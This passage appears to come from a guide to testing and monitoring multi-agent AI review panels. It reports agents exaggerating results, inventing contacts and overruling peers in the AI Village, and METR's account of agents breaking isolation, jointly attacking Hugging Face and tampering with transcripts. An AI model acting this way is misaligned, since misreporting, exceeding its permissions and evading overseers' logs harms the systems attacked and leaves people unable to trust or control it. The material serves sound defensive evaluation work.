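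The persona test needs only five rotations to put each of five personas in every seat once. If the panel catches a fault only when the security persona runs on a particular model, the company depends on that pairing and should keep it fixed. The company should also run the panel once without any titles, as the effect of the doctor's description suggests.

The company can vary the starting majority by using real reviews from the first test. It opens one set of runs with four recorded "approve" reviews and one "hold" review, and another set with the numbers reversed. If the panel approves a change in 80% of runs from the first start and 35% from the second, many of its decisions depend on which answers happened to come first. If a group keeps a shared record, the company should also check whether agents return to their earlier decision after a temporary majority leaves, since agents with fixed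 opinions can permanently change a group's decision.

With six comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly one in four. The company should therefore repeat an alarming comparison with fresh runs before it redesigns the panel, and keep the launch on hold in the meantime. But if the panel has approved a dangerous change even once, the company already knows that such a serious failure can happen.

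### What one hostile member can do

An agent can be unreliable without being an attacker. In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, only one agent could see a map, and it misreported 72 of the 128 values it passed on, even though its prompt told it to put the team's score ahead of its own. A company that adds a model from another supplier also has to consider that someone might tamper with the model.

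*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured what a group gains from an honest newcomer and loses to a hostile one. Three agents answered maths problems and then debated them, with five rounds in total. The group was either three copies of one model or two copies and a newcomer, a different model that tried either to answer correctly or to lead the others to a wrong answer. The newcomer was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the first two rows of the table and the small model Gemma 2B in the third. The scores show how often the copies were right at the end, excluding the newcomer's answers.

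| Copies | Problems | Three copies (%) | With an honest newcomer (%) | With a hostile newcomer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | hard maths | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | hard maths | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 1B | school maths | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

The Llama 70B agents started at about 44% accuracy in all three groups, so the later differences came from the new agent. An honest new agent raised their accuracy by 29 points, and a hostile one halved it. GPT-4.1 gained less and lost almost nothing. These gains aren't evidence that mixing models helps in itself, because the experiment has no group with three copies of gpt-oss-120b. If that model is much better at maths than Llama, the Llama agents may have adopted its correct answers.

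Nilayam and colleagues also calculate how likely a newcomer would have to be hostile before adding it does more harm than good. If an honest newcomer adds $g$ points and a hostile one takes away $l$, adding a model of unknown intent helps on average as long as the chance of hostility is below

$$q^* = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

They measure gains and losses by the share of changed answers that end up wrong, and get limits of 98.4%, 87.6% and 76.5% for the three rows. With the hostile newcomer, the Llama 70B agents change their answers in 44% of cases, compared with 12% among three copies, so far more answers go wrong. This measure barely reflects that harm, because the share of changed answers that are wrong is 90% with the newcomer and 89% among three copies. If we use the final accuracy from the table instead, the limits are 59%, 96% and 34%.

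Even these limits give equal weight to a gained answer and a lost one. But on the software panel, a faulty release costs $500 and a needless delay costs $20, so a small chance of a hostile member can outweigh a better average.

A different model may also protect a group that already has a hostile member. In this part of the study, the hostile agent was a copy of the same model as the others. Nilayam and colleagues counted how often all the honest agents were right at the start but at least one no longer had the right answer by the end, as a share of the problems they all had right at the start. With Llama 70B, the rate was 31%. It was 6% when gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the two honest copies. With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 9.1% to 5.4% on hard maths and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science problems.

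The rates aren't fully comparable, because the lower ones include answers from gpt-oss-120b, which counts as one of the two honest agents. Part of the improvement may only mean that this model is harder to mislead, and the remaining copy may or may not have become safer.

The study covers a single hostile agent and problems with a clear right answer, so it doesn't show what several hostile agents could do together or how well a group would do on matters of judgment. The company should therefore test a hostile member in each seat, particularly seats with special powers such as the chair's. If the panel approves none of 60 seriously faulty changes when a given seat is compromised, the company can put an upper bound of about 5% on how often the panel would approve such changes under that kind of attack.

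### Groups observed outside controlled experiments

Groups that run for days or months can develop problems that a short test misses. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* describes the AI Village, a public experiment by the British non-profit Sage in which models from different developers work on shared and competing tasks. The experiment started with four models and had 11 by March 2026.

The models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude models persisted when they ran into software faults, but they exaggerated their results, and one claimed to have won a game it hadn't won. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself coordinator of a project and ordered another agent to stop working on a document. Most models cooperated even when they were supposed to compete, often sharing answers during contests.

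These observations can't isolate the effect of mixing models, because models joined and left, the tasks changed, and nobody ran the same tasks with a single-model group. They are still useful for designing the test that includes an unreliable member. On the software panel, an agent that falsely reports that all tests have passed may be more likely than a deliberate attacker.

The largest documented case is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack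 began, over 90% joined.

These figures don't measure how likely an ordinary agent is to join such an action. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that looked for a way to communicate often had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not compare this population with any other, so the case doesn't show whether a more even mix of models would have made the attack less likely. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts, and warns that their analysis probably contains errors.

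The case does show that agents can form a group even when the designer didn't plan one. METR believes that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A company that runs many separate agents on shared systems should therefore check whether they can communicate with each other, and treat them as a group if they can.

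### What to log after launch

The tests describe the panel at one moment, and both the panel and the work it receives will change. The program should store the following for every decision:

- each agent's answer before the discussion, its final answer and the group's decision
- the exact version of every model, with all prompts and settings
- all messages between agents, and any attempt to communicate by another route
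- the correct decision, if it becomes known later

The agents must not be able to edit these records. METR found that agents had tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

The agreement rate is the easiest figure to watch. Suppose all five agents gave the same final answer on 60% of the changes in the tests. In a week with 100 decisions, this share would usually fall between 50% and 70% by chance alone. If it rises to 80%, the company should look at the agents' answers before the discussion. If those also match more often, the changes may have become easier, or a model update may have made the agents more alike. If only the final answers match more often, the agents have probably started to follow each other more.

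Error overlap takes longer to measure because the company has to learn which decisions were wrong. Some faulty releases cause crashes, but the company gets no such signal when a sound change is held. It should have engineers check a random sample of approved and held changes, including some on which all the agents agreed. It can then calculate how often two agents make the same mistake and compare that rate with the one from before the launch.

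A model update can change the group even if the company changes nothing. An update affects all the agents at once in a single-model group, and may upset the balance between the models in a mixed one. A mixed group also becomes less mixed if a supplier replaces its model with one that resembles another member. Where possible, the company should keep the old version running until the new one has passed the same six tests. If the supplier updates the model without allowing this, the panel can go back to making recommendations to an engineer until the company has repeated the tests.

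The company can't take these test results from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its evaluations, unless the developer tested a comparable group. It should check the card for the number of agents, the models they ran on, how they communicated and the number of complete runs. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents are not enough to prevent group failures. Their simulations are too small to establish this for current systems, but they are enough reason not to rely on safety results for a single agent.

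METR also wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Each investigation can supply a new case for the tests before the next launch. The software company can likewise add every serious mistake its panel makes to its test set, together with the models, prompts and opening answers that led to it.
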